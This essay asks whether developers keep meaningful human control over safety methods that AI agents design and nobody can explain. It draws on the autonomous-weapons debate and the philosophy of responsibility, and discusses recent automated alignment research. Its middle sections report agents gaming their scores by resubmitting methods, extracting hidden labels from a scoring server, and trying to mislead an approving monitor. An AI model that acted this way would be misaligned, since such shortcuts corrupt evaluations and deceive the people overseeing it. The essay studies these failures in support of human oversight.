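# Meaningful Human Control over AI-Made Safeguards That Nobody Can Explain

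## From autonomous weapons to AI safeguards

Meaningful human control is a standard for machines that act with little supervision. A system meets the standard when people have the kind of control over it that keeps them morally responsible for what it does. Being near the machine or having a button to press is not enough. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own once switched on. Writers on ethics and engineering have since applied it to self-driving cars, medical software and artificial intelligence in general.

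The idea of meaningful human control has more recently come up in AI research. Researchers have started letting AI systems design the methods that keep other AI systems honest and harmless, and some of these methods may work for reasons no human can explain. This raises the question of whether people who select, test and monitor such a method control it in the sense used in the debate over autonomous weapons.

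### The campaign against autonomous weapons

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by a British non-profit group that campaigns on weapons. The group had noticed a mismatch between two UK government statements. In March 2013 a minister assured the House of Lords that weapons would always operate under human control, but the Ministry of Defence had written in a 2011 doctrine note that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and could be entirely lawful. Article 36 replied that people always set some of a mission's parameters, so a promise of human control alone rules out hardly any weapon. The group wanted the people who plan and launch an attack to have adequate information, including why the system proposes a particular object as a target. It also wanted a person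 to start the attack by a positive act, and it wanted the people who weigh the information and carry out the attack to be accountable for the outcome.

Three years later, Article 36 (2016) explained the reasoning behind the demand in a background paper for UN talks in Geneva. The group started from two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and a human who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates they should, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. It concluded that human control is necessary and has to be substantial. It used "meaningful" as the label for that threshold and openly left governments to work out where it lies.

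It did outline what they should consider. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, meaning that practical users can understand how it works. Users need accurate information about their aim, the technology and the setting. Humans must make timely judgments and may need the power to intervene, and accountability has to cover the makers of the system as well as the commander. The group set no minimum and wrote only that technology that is unpredictable, unreliable and opaque by design is harder to control. Its text therefore does not rule out an unexplained safeguard, as a strict reading of "transparent" would.

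The demand for meaningful human control applies to individual attacks because international humanitarian law, the law of war, places its duties on humans and requires those who plan an attack to judge it in its circumstances. Article 36 feared that autonomy would stretch the idea of "an attack" until a single human decision covered events over a wide area and a long time, most of which nobody had considered. This problem is acute for software, because one decision to release a safeguard covers every conversation the AI model has afterwards.

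### The responsibility gap

An older worry behind the call for accountability is the responsibility gap, in which a system causes harm and no human fairly bears the responsibility. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) is the classic statement of this idea, and its argument begins with ordinary machines. Matthias argues that people are responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. An operating manual transfers control of a machine from its maker to its user, because the user can predict from it what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is therefore to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault, because candles do not explode in normal use.

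A learning machine upsets this arrangement. Matthias describes lifts in an office tower that adapt to the traffic in the building. One of them might leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting at considerable cost. Even if the manufacturer can prove that waiting times will approach an optimum in the long run, it could not have foreseen or prevented this failure, because the lift had changed its own settings after installation. Nobody had enough control over the event to be responsible for it. Matthias did not expect society to give up such machines, and he concluded that it would have to find a legal and moral way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

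He had already considered programs written by programs. Genetic programming, which breeds software through variation and selection, produces code that no human wrote, and the programmer becomes a creator of "software organisms" who cannot check them for errors. An AI-made safeguard closely resembles such code. One difference is that a training method can stay fixed once developers have picked it, which lets them test it repeatedly before anyone relies on it.

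Tests would not have satisfied Matthias, who wrote in a footnote that it does not help to know that 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, because a statistical fact is no guarantee against errors. But in another footnote he allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly warning of the dangers. Someone can therefore be responsible for deciding to put a system into use even when no one is responsible for its particular acts.

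### Why a human in the loop is not enough

Putting a human "in the loop", so that a system cannot complete its action without a human step, does not by itself ensure meaningful control. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) illustrates this with a person who sits in a room with instructions to press a button whenever a light bulb goes on. Each press fires a weapon. The person fires every shot but knows nothing about the circumstances or the consequences, so human control over the weapon is far from meaningful.

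Relying on machines does not by itself rule out meaningful human control. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range knows about it only from sensors and computers, and another computer steers the missile. Horowitz and Scharre count this as meaningful control, because the pilot combines the readings with knowledge of the weapon and the situation to judge whether the shot is lawful and appropriate. They take the same view of the automatic defences against incoming missiles, rockets and planes that at least 30 countries had in 2015. Humans don't need to approve each shot, but they set the rules of engagement, decide when to switch the system on, and supervise it so that they can switch it off. Such arrangements can still fail badly. Early in the Iraq War of 2003, the American Patriot air defence system shot down two aircraft from its own coalition and killed the pilots, which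 Horowitz and Scharre cite as a real case of a malfunctioning weapon, rather than a human, choosing the wrong target.

In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, to which staff of Article 36 belonged, demanded that commanders have full awareness of the target area. Horowitz and Scharre considered this too strict and objected that, by this standard, people have lacked control over their weapons since at least the invention of the catapult. They proposed instead that operators should make informed, conscious decisions and know enough to be sure that what they do is lawful, and that proper design, testing and training should make control over the weapon effective. They therefore count testing towards control, whereas Matthias gave statistics no weight. This disagreement matters to developers whose main evidence about a safeguard is test results.

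In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) discuss the button case and distinguish several ways a person can be present without having meaningful control. The person may influence one part of a process but not the morally important part, or may lack information or real options. Even someone who makes a substantial and deliberate contribution may be unable to respond well under the circumstances, or may misjudge what the system can do, a mistake experts are as open to as a bored operator.

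### The UN talks and American policy in late 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. In September 2026 an expert group under the convention agreed on elements for a possible instrument, without settling whether it would be legally binding. A week-long conference in Geneva then ended on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook, and the UN Secretary-General had wanted a legally binding deal in 2026, but neither happened. Activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States for the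 outcome.

American officials have never adopted the phrase "meaningful human control". A 2012 Department of Defense directive, revised in 2023, requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level may vary by weapon or setting. The directive does not require manual control, and humans need only decide, with due care, how, when, where and why to use the weapon. At a session in March 2026, the US delegation opposed the term "human control" and reportedly offered "good faith human judgment and care" instead, which other delegations found too weak. The difference is substantive, because a commander can finish exercising judgment before launch, whereas control suggests some continuing hold on what happens afterwards.

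Meaningful human control has no agreed definition. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe it as still mainly an academic construct that is not yet part of humanitarian law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued in 2018 that without a theory of what the phrase means, neither lawmakers nor engineers can tell which rules or designs follow from it.

### Guidance control

They looked for a theory in the philosophy of free will, where the kind of control that responsibility requires is a central topic. They borrowed a compatibilist view, which holds that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes, perhaps deterministic ones. This view suits the purpose because if responsibility does not depend on a special power that only human choice has, then handing part of a decision to a machine does not automatically remove responsibility.

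In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza use the term "guidance control" for the control that makes a person responsible for an action. A person has it when the action comes from a mechanism (roughly, a way of making decisions) that responds to reasons and is the person's own.

A mechanism responds to reasons if, across a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, it would register strong reasons for or against an act and lead the person to behave accordingly. Suppose a woman with agoraphobia sees from her window that someone in the street needs help. She agrees that she ought to help and could do so without serious risk, but her phobia stops her from acting on that reason, and she stays inside. The condition concerns how the mechanism would work in circumstances other than the actual one, so a record of good behaviour does not prove that a person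 meets it.

A person owns a decision-making mechanism when she has taken responsibility for it. She sees that her decisions affect the world and that others may react to her morally because of them, and she has appropriate evidence for both beliefs. A brainwashed person lacks this ownership because she acts on somebody else's reasons, even though she may weigh considerations and adjust to new facts competently.

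Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a contrasting case, in which someone is responsible for an outcome she could not predict. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that she is relying on chance, and she cannot blame the coin for the result. But she knows exactly what sort of device a coin is, whereas developers may not know as much about a safeguard that none of them can explain.

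### From persons to machines

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend guidance control to machines by treating an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act. The conditions on a person's decision-making then apply to the people and the machine together. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, which requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts, so that it would change if they did. Ownership becomes the tracing condition, which requires at least one human in the chain of design and use to understand, or be able to understand, both what the system can do and that others may hold them to account for it. Meaningful human control requires both conditions, but neither requires a human to approve each action as it happens. The account therefore differs from the view of critics of autonomous weapons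 who insist on a human decision shortly before every attack.

The two philosophers meant the account to apply beyond weapons. They used self-driving cars as a first example and wrote that their ideas hold equally for automated decisions based on machine learning. They reasoned that traffic accidents, medical treatment and the abuse of personal data can affect people's lives as much as military operations do.

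Others have widened the idea further and made it stricter in one respect. Liu and Xu call interpretability the basis of meaningful human control because, in their view, people can intervene effectively only if they understand how a system reaches its decisions. On that view, an unexplained safeguard fails whatever its test results. The tracing condition is worded in terms of a system's capabilities and possible effects, and a person might understand what a system does without understanding how it does it. One of the main disputes is how far that is possible for a safeguard.

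### Safeguards that AI systems design

A safeguard is a training method, filter or monitor that developers use to keep an AI system's behaviour acceptable. A training method changes the model, for instance by rewarding it for replying "I don't know" when it lacks an answer. A filter blocks certain requests from users or replies from the model. Monitors, which are often AI models too, check the system's behaviour while it runs and alert someone when it looks wrong. The developers are the people at an AI company who choose, test, approve and oversee its safeguards.

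An AI-made safeguard is one for which humans set the goal and judged the result, but AI systems found most of the design. Companies have practical reasons to want such safeguards. Few people are skilled at designing safeguards, and a new model may need new ones by its release date. AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little direction, can run many experiments at once and try combinations a person would not think of. There is also a concern that safeguards will fall behind the models if AI speeds up the work of making models more capable while safety research continues at human speed.

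Competition also creates pressure to accept less control. Horowitz and Scharre warned that armed forces seeking a battlefield advantage could accept weapons they have less control over. A company trying to release its model before a rival faces a similar temptation to use a safeguard that scores well but that nobody understands.

Consider a hypothetical company whose model sometimes deceives its users, for example by reporting that it has checked a calculation when it has not. The developers assign a group of AI agents to reduce this deception without making the model less useful. The agents propose training recipes, try them out, score the results and build on the better ones until they have about 150 scored candidates. The developers pick one and run it through held-out tests, which they have kept from the agents so that a recipe cannot do well merely by fitting the tests the agents could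 see. After the recipe passes, the company uses it to train its model, releases the model and monitors its conversations for signs of deception.

The developers can read every line of the recipe's code and repeat every measurement, but they cannot say why training a model this way makes it deceive less, and they cannot confirm the explanations the agents give when asked. The company and the figure of 150 are invented, although the arrangement resembles experiments in automated alignment research from 2026. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven did not discuss a case like this, so a verdict has to be inferred from what they required of weapons and cars.

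In some ways the developers resemble the person with the light bulb, since they approve when a score goes up. But they also chose the goal and held back the tests. Like supervisors of an automatic missile defence, they decided when to switch the system on and can still switch it off. They know a good deal about what the recipe has done so far but almost nothing about why. Do they control it in a way that would keep them responsible for what the model does next?

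## How AI systems make safeguards, and what can be opaque about them

The developers in the example can read their recipe but cannot say why it works. Whether they control it depends partly on what they don't know and whether they could find out.

In his work on computer simulations, the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys defined a system as opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all the things about it that would explain what it does. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, applies this definition to machine learning. A program can therefore be opaque to a bank clerk but clear to the engineer who wrote it, and the clerk may understand it next year. Humphreys called a system essentially opaque if the person could never come to know these things, "given the nature of X", where X is the knower (quoted in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based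 Science*, 2026). Zednik points out that this impossibility is practical and depends on how much time, money and computing power people have. Better tools can therefore make it possible to understand a system that no human could follow before, though someone would still have to examine it.

An explanation can be missing for four different things about a safeguard.

| What may lack an explanation | Nobody has looked yet | No human could follow it |
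|---|---|---|
| The trained weights | Nobody has studied the parts of the network that produce the behaviour | The numbers interact in too many ways for any summary that a person could grasp |
| The reason a readable recipe works | Nobody has removed its steps one by one to see which matter | The recipe exploits patterns for which people have no concepts |
| The argument that the result is safe | Nobody has checked whether the test results share a mistaken assumption | The argument uses ideas that humans cannot evaluate |
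| The search that produced the recipe | The logs exist but nobody has read them | The logs are too long to read, or do not show why an agent tried an idea |

### Ordinary training is already opaque

A neural network, the kind of program behind current language models, turns inputs into outputs using a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers choose a network design, a set of examples and a measure of error, but they do not choose the weights. A training algorithm sets those by adjusting them in small steps to reduce the error.

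According to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), this procedure is not mysterious, and anyone with access can inspect the finished weights. But nobody can take in how the weights jointly produce the network's behaviour. One reason, according to *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), is that the network develops its own algorithm during training, so the people who wrote the training code do not know what that algorithm is.

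Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, think that people understand neither which patterns a finished network relies on nor, even with full access to the training process, why its weights developed as they did. Some networks fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well, and others suddenly master a task long after they have memorised the examples. Both effects surprised specialists, who then had to look for explanations. Stein and Raidl trace the difficulty to three features of training: small differences in the starting weights can lead to very different results, each adjustment affects the next, and the whole course depends on the particular training data. Removing these features would change how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be impossible to remove.

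All of this is also true when a human writes the recipe. AI authorship doesn't make the weights more opaque, because the same kind of algorithm adjusts them in either case. If opaque weights were enough to defeat control, no company would control any language model, whoever designed its safeguards. Any opacity that AI authorship adds must be in the recipe, the search or the argument for safety. Two studies from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, give some idea of how much AI authorship adds at present.

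### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In the first study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents an open research problem called weak-to-strong supervision. Humans may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers imitate that situation by having a small model teach a larger one. The teacher labels examples, often wrongly, and the student trains on those labels. The aim is for the student to outperform its teacher.

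The measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the student's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent, a student that scores 75 per cent has recovered 0.75 of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

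Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each in its own isolated computing environment. They shared a forum for findings and a store for code, and a remote server scored their submissions without giving them the correct labels. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies was preferred. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days. This took 800 agent-hours and cost roughly $18,000 in computing and model fees.

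The researchers gave the agents little direction. Each agent got a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the data. Without these starting points, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made less progress. Prescribing a fixed sequence of research steps also made the results worse.

The figure of 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit to the scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. Performance on new tasks is a better guide. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap when the task was to check maths answers and 0.47 when it was to check computer code, which was still double the human baseline. Another leading method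 recovered 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which are much less accurate for code.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as EM Posterior, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original setting. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the method that recovered 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the model's preferences too crudely, but also acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models on which the agents found them.

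The agents also raised their scores without solving the problem. On maths, one agent found that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it didn't need the teacher. On code, agents either ran the programs or grouped them by the language model that had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often correct. Others tried many random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that fix how a training run begins, and kept the one that happened to score highest. Agents also extracted hidden labels from the scoring server by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries.

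On maths and code, some shortcuts that exploited quirks of the training data also did well on out-of-distribution tests. These tests use data that differ from the training data, so such shortcuts normally fail them, but here the new data presumably had the same quirks. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

### Overlap Density, a recipe that is easy to read

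Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' methods simple and intuitive but called a few "alien". Their example is Overlap Density, which recovered 0.75 of the gap.

The recipe starts with the teacher's labels. A program runs each example through the student before any training and records the list of numbers by which the network represents it. These numbers place the examples on a kind of map, where similar examples lie close together. The program then gives each example four scores:

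- how well a simple statistical model, fitted to other examples, predicts the teacher's label from the example's position on the map
- what share of the example's nearest neighbours have the same label
- how crowded that part of the map is
- how close the teacher's confidence comes to a moderate level, around 89 per cent.

The program puts the four scores on a common scale and computes a weighted sum. It keeps the best half of the examples, balanced between the two possible labels, and trains the student on them without correcting any labels.

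Each step makes some sense. A label that agrees with the labels of similar examples is less likely to be a mistake. According to the comments in the code, moderate confidence is preferable because a teacher that is too confident may be using a shortcut, and one that is very unsure adds mostly noise. It is harder to see why these steps together should recover three quarters of the gap. One of the methods that the human researchers tuned also trained the student only on labels the teacher was confident about, and none of those methods recovered more than 0.23 of the gap.

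The name predates the experiment and comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024). The paper studies examples that contain both an easy pattern that the teacher can use and a hard pattern that only the student can learn. The teacher usually labels these overlapping examples correctly because of the easy pattern. The student learns the hard pattern from those correct labels, and can then handle examples that contain only the hard pattern. Shin and colleagues used this idea to derive a bound on the student's error, and in their experiments a higher density of overlapping examples was associated with better student performance.

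But they find the overlapping examples differently. Their procedure sets aside the examples on which the teacher has low confidence, since these probably contain only the hard pattern. From the rest, it picks the examples whose representations align most closely with one of those set aside. The agents' recipe makes no such comparison and favours examples in crowded regions whose neighbours share their label. Many of these might contain only the easy pattern, which would teach the student nothing new. The theory may therefore explain the agents' result or have little to do with it. Researchers could start to find out by running both procedures on the same data and comparing the examples they select, so the question is unexamined rather than beyond people's ability to answer.

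Wen and colleagues write that the methods their agents produced remain understandable to humans, and that understanding and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. Their study shows that agents can produce useful alignment methods, but it contains no example of a method that humans cannot understand.

### Ten alignment failures

Weak-to-strong supervision is a research problem, and a solution to it would not by itself make a model behave well. The second study is closer to the hypothetical company. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour:

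- deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), hallucination and concealing uncertainty
- compliance with harmful requests in disguise (jailbreaks) and with instructions hidden in documents (prompt injection)
- power seeking, reward hacking, social bias and violations of privacy.

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, after other agents had surveyed the literature. They trained small open models with two to seven billion parameters, and each method got about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks. It measured how far the method had closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score on each benchmark, then combined the results so that a method had to improve every benchmark score to get above zero. The rules excluded methods that clearly damaged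 the model's general abilities or copied answers from a stronger model.

The agents proposed 1,601 methods. For all ten failures, the model trained with the top method also did better than the untrained model on a held-out benchmark, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The researchers then tested the models with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model generates scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior from another. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and at almost every conversation length.

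Scores for following instructions fell with all ten of the reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods still passed the ability check because its samples were too small to distinguish such a drop from chance. A team that worked with only one prompt-injection benchmark closed 71 per cent of the gap on it but only 2 per cent on a related benchmark, and its model did worse than the untrained model on another. In the deception audits, a method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well as the winner.

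In another trial, agents worked on ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring version, at 48, refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed all the checks scored 22.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents needed an average of 6.4 hours of searching to do so. However, the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so was partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, and conclude only that agents can supply promising methods in numbers that humans cannot match. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve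 their results.

The most realistic trial used a model close to a commercial product, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, had to repair it. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and brought the model to 65 per cent on the Petri audit, against 72 per cent for the released version. The winning solution needed only about 2,400 training examples. Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not propose new training methods. Because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's audit score, the audit no longer served as an independent test. The audit also covered only the ten failures.

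### The agents' reasons and the real reasons

Most of the recipes in the second study were familiar. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on earlier human work. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were both based on training the model to give the same answer with and without pressure. The agent's version added pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so the model had to respond to whether the statement was true and could not just learn to contradict any added text. The agent's method closed 82 per cent of the gap to a perfect score.

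Anyone can understand that reasoning, but the score does not show that it is correct, because the method might have worked for some other reason. Finding out requires changing parts of the method and comparing the results. Chen and colleagues did something like this for sycophancy by repeating the search with certain techniques forbidden. When agents could only train the model to imitate example answers, their best method closed 4.5 per cent of the distance, even though they could construct the examples however they liked. Allowing one more technique, which compares the model's outputs with those of a frozen copy of itself, raised this to 18.7 per cent, and removing all restrictions raised it to 26.4 per cent. In this case, the training objective mattered much more than the data. That is only part of an explanation, and it rests on one run of each kind, but it shows that people can still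 learn a good deal about why such methods work through experiments like this.

AI-made safeguards could become harder to understand. For each of the ten failures, the recipes grew more complex during the search, according to an AI model's ratings. Chen and colleagues also ran searches that accepted only methods an AI judge found surprising. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, well above the scores of the human ideas. When asked, agents can therefore move away from what humans would try, but the results so far are mixed. In the audits, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

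### A search too long to read

A human researcher who invents a method can usually explain why she tried it. The agents' records are better than such an explanation in one respect, because they include every failed idea, which published papers leave out. But nobody has time to read them all. Chen and colleagues used an AI monitor that split each record into chunks, summarised them and scored them for signs of cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the suspicious cases in full. The same model had done the research, so its review may have had the same blind spots.

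The monitoring flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent) for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the monitor that approved proposals. Some cases fell into more than one group. None of the 39 became a reported method. The 2.4 per cent includes only cheating that the monitor could detect, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to hide it.

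A person could read any page of these logs, but not all of them, and even reading them all would not show why the weights of Claude Opus 4.8 produced one idea rather than another. A recipe works just as well if its origin is obscure. But the search affects how far a good score can be trusted, because the best of 150 noisy results looks better than it is. Developers therefore need to know at least how many attempts the agents made and which shortcuts they tried.

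### The argument that the result is safe

Developers still have to use test results to decide whether to release a model. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examine this step. They consider whether humans could trust an estimate of the risk that a new model is scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

They see two main difficulties. Developers cannot safely test whether a model would do serious harm by giving it the chance, so they have to rely on proxies such as honesty tests and judge how much these reveal. Developers must also combine many results whose errors may be connected. Ten papers that each find no sign of scheming may provide little more evidence than one if all ten assume the same mistaken theory of how models behave.

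Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI authorship to make them worse. Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones that humans miss. Agents also make mistakes that people would not look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to a model that it is being tested. Copies of one model tend to share their errors, and together they produce more work than people can review carefully. Solutions for superintelligent systems might also depend on arguments that humans cannot follow, because those arguments use alien concepts or patterns drawn from vast amounts of data.

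Only this last point concerns something no human could understand, and Bowkis and colleagues raise it as a possibility for future systems. The others make errors harder to find, but a careful enough reviewer could still find them.

Chen and colleagues reply that their own task is comparatively safe to automate, because benchmarks chosen in advance measure whether a fix works. This prevents an agent from winning approval with a persuasive but mistaken report, but somebody still has to judge whether better scores mean a safer model. In the hypothetical company, the developers make that judgment themselves and can follow their own argument for releasing the model. But the argument lacks a premise about why the recipe works, which would help them tell whether its good results will continue in new circumstances. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to write more of these safety arguments as automation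 advances, in terms increasingly unfamiliar to humans.

### "Alien science" and training for legibility

Anthropic warns that AI models' ideas could become much harder to verify and might lead to an "alien science". Wen and colleagues expect this to happen if agents are rewarded only for outcomes, and write that science would then be "merely hill-climbing", the pursuit of a higher score without understanding. The reasoning behind this forecast is plausible. If only the score counts, nothing in the search favors a method that people understand over a slightly better one that they do not.

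Chen and colleagues required an agent to write a short paper before training a model, setting out the method, the reasons for expecting it to work, the data and at least five related works. The system froze the paper before any results came in and later posted it unchanged alongside them, so the agent could not invent a rationale afterwards. A monitor also rejected any method whose code differed materially from the paper. Readers can therefore see what the agent did and the reason it gave beforehand, although that reason may still be wrong.

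Wen and colleagues suggest going further and training agents for legibility, so that humans can check their work. They do not give a procedure, but one already exists for maths problems. In a prover-verifier game, one model writes solutions and a weaker model learns to tell correct ones from incorrect ones. The writer earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the weaker model and, in a second role, for incorrect solutions that convince it. The weaker model becomes harder to fool, and the writer has to produce solutions that a less capable reader can check.

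Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who co-wrote both Anthropic studies, tested this with other researchers in 2024 and found that it made the model less accurate, a loss they called the legibility tax. On school maths problems, the model trained in this way was right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained only to be correct. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second, the translator, rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. In their experiment, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the translated solutions 56.9 per cent, compared with 22.3 per cent for a version of the older approach. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

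Either approach would be difficult to apply to safeguards. The weaker model learns from problems with known answers, and nobody has an answer key for why a training recipe makes a model more honest. The translator's reasoning may also differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, because Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if it reaches the same final answer as the original solution. This hardly matters in mathematics, where a valid proof establishes its conclusion however anyone found it. But developers of a safeguard need to know what makes it work to predict when it will stop working.

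## The tracking condition

To predict when a safeguard will stop working, developers need to know how it would behave in situations that have not come up yet. The tracking condition, which requires a system's behaviour to change with the relevant moral reasons and facts, is about such situations. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based the condition on guidance control, but took the word "tracking" and much of its exact meaning from a theory of knowledge.

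### Nozick's two conditionals

The philosopher Robert Nozick wanted to explain how knowledge differs from a belief that happens to be true. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the problem with a tennis match. A viewer sees Federer serving for the Wimbledon title against Nadal and switches off the television, convinced that Federer is this year's champion. He doesn't realize that rain stopped play while he was making coffee, and that the BBC is showing last year's final between the same two players. Federer goes on to win this year's match too. The viewer has good grounds for his belief, and it is true, but he doesn't know that Federer won, because he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

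Nozick's answer, published in 1981, was that a belief counts as knowledge only if it follows the truth. Barrington (2020), in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, sets out the two conditionals that express this. Let p be a statement, B(p) the person's belief in it, ¬ "not", and the arrow "if this were so, that would be so":

- ¬p → ¬B(p): if p were false, the person would not believe it.
- p → B(p): if p were true, the person would believe it.

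To judge a conditional written with Nozick's arrow, a person has to imagine circumstances that differ as little as possible from the real ones and ask what would happen there. This differs from the "if" of elementary logic, where a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. The tennis viewer fails the first conditional. The second requires the belief to survive small changes that leave p true, so it isn't empty even when p is already true.

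Nozick had to add a qualification about methods. A grandmother sees her grandson running around and knows that he is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him at home and told her he was fine, so she would still have believed he was well. Nozick therefore counts only cases in which she uses the same method, looking at him. Barrington objects that Nozick gives no principled way to say what the method is. If it is "watching him run around", the only cases left in which the boy is ill are those in which he still runs around, and she would wrongly believe he is well.

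Safeguards raise the same problem, because a training recipe may make one model more honest and do nothing for another. The claim that a recipe would prevent deception therefore means little until the developers say which model and what kinds of conversation it covers. The claim is too narrow to be useful if it covers only the prompts in their benchmark, and probably false if it covers every model.

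### Following the facts and following the reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven first apply the conditionals to a machine that informs a person. Suppose an officer uses a system to find out whether children are at a target. The system tracks that fact if it would report children when they were there and would not report them when they were not.

For control, this is only half of what they require. The system must also track the moral reasons of the relevant people and put them into effect. If there were no children at the target but young men carrying explosives, the officer might have reason to consider an attack, and the system's behaviour should change accordingly. They call this a dual tracking relation. With F for a relevant fact and R for a relevant moral reason, it comes to this:

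- F → the system registers F, and ¬F → it does not.
- R → the system acts on R, and ¬R → it does not.

A failure in the first line usually causes one in the second. In 2016 a driver died when his car, in autonomous mode, mistook a large white truck for part of the sky. He had good reason to want the car to stop, but that reason could not affect what the car did because it had not registered a truck. The second line can also fail on its own. A monitor might correctly recognise a deceptive reply and still do nothing because nobody had connected it to an alarm.

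### What has to be shown, and how much is enough

The full condition says that a system should "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the relevant human moral reasons. Nozick's theory has no such requirement, and one of Barrington's objections to it shows what the two adverbs add. A patient can choose between a reliable medical test and one that a mass of evidence has discredited. She picks the discredited test, which happens to be very accurate, and it comes back positive. Her belief that she has the disease tracks the truth, since the test would have been negative if she were healthy. But she had no good reason to trust the test, so Barrington denies that she knows she has the disease.

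Developers could be in her position. Their recipe might prevent deception in every situation that will ever arise, but if nobody could show this, the system would not meet the condition as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven word it. The philosopher Emanuele Ratti reads it the same way in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. He adapts tracking to scientific tools, which have to respond to the standards of their discipline, and writes that the condition does not hold if one cannot establish that they respond to those standards. For an unexplained safeguard, nearly all the evidence would have to come from tests.

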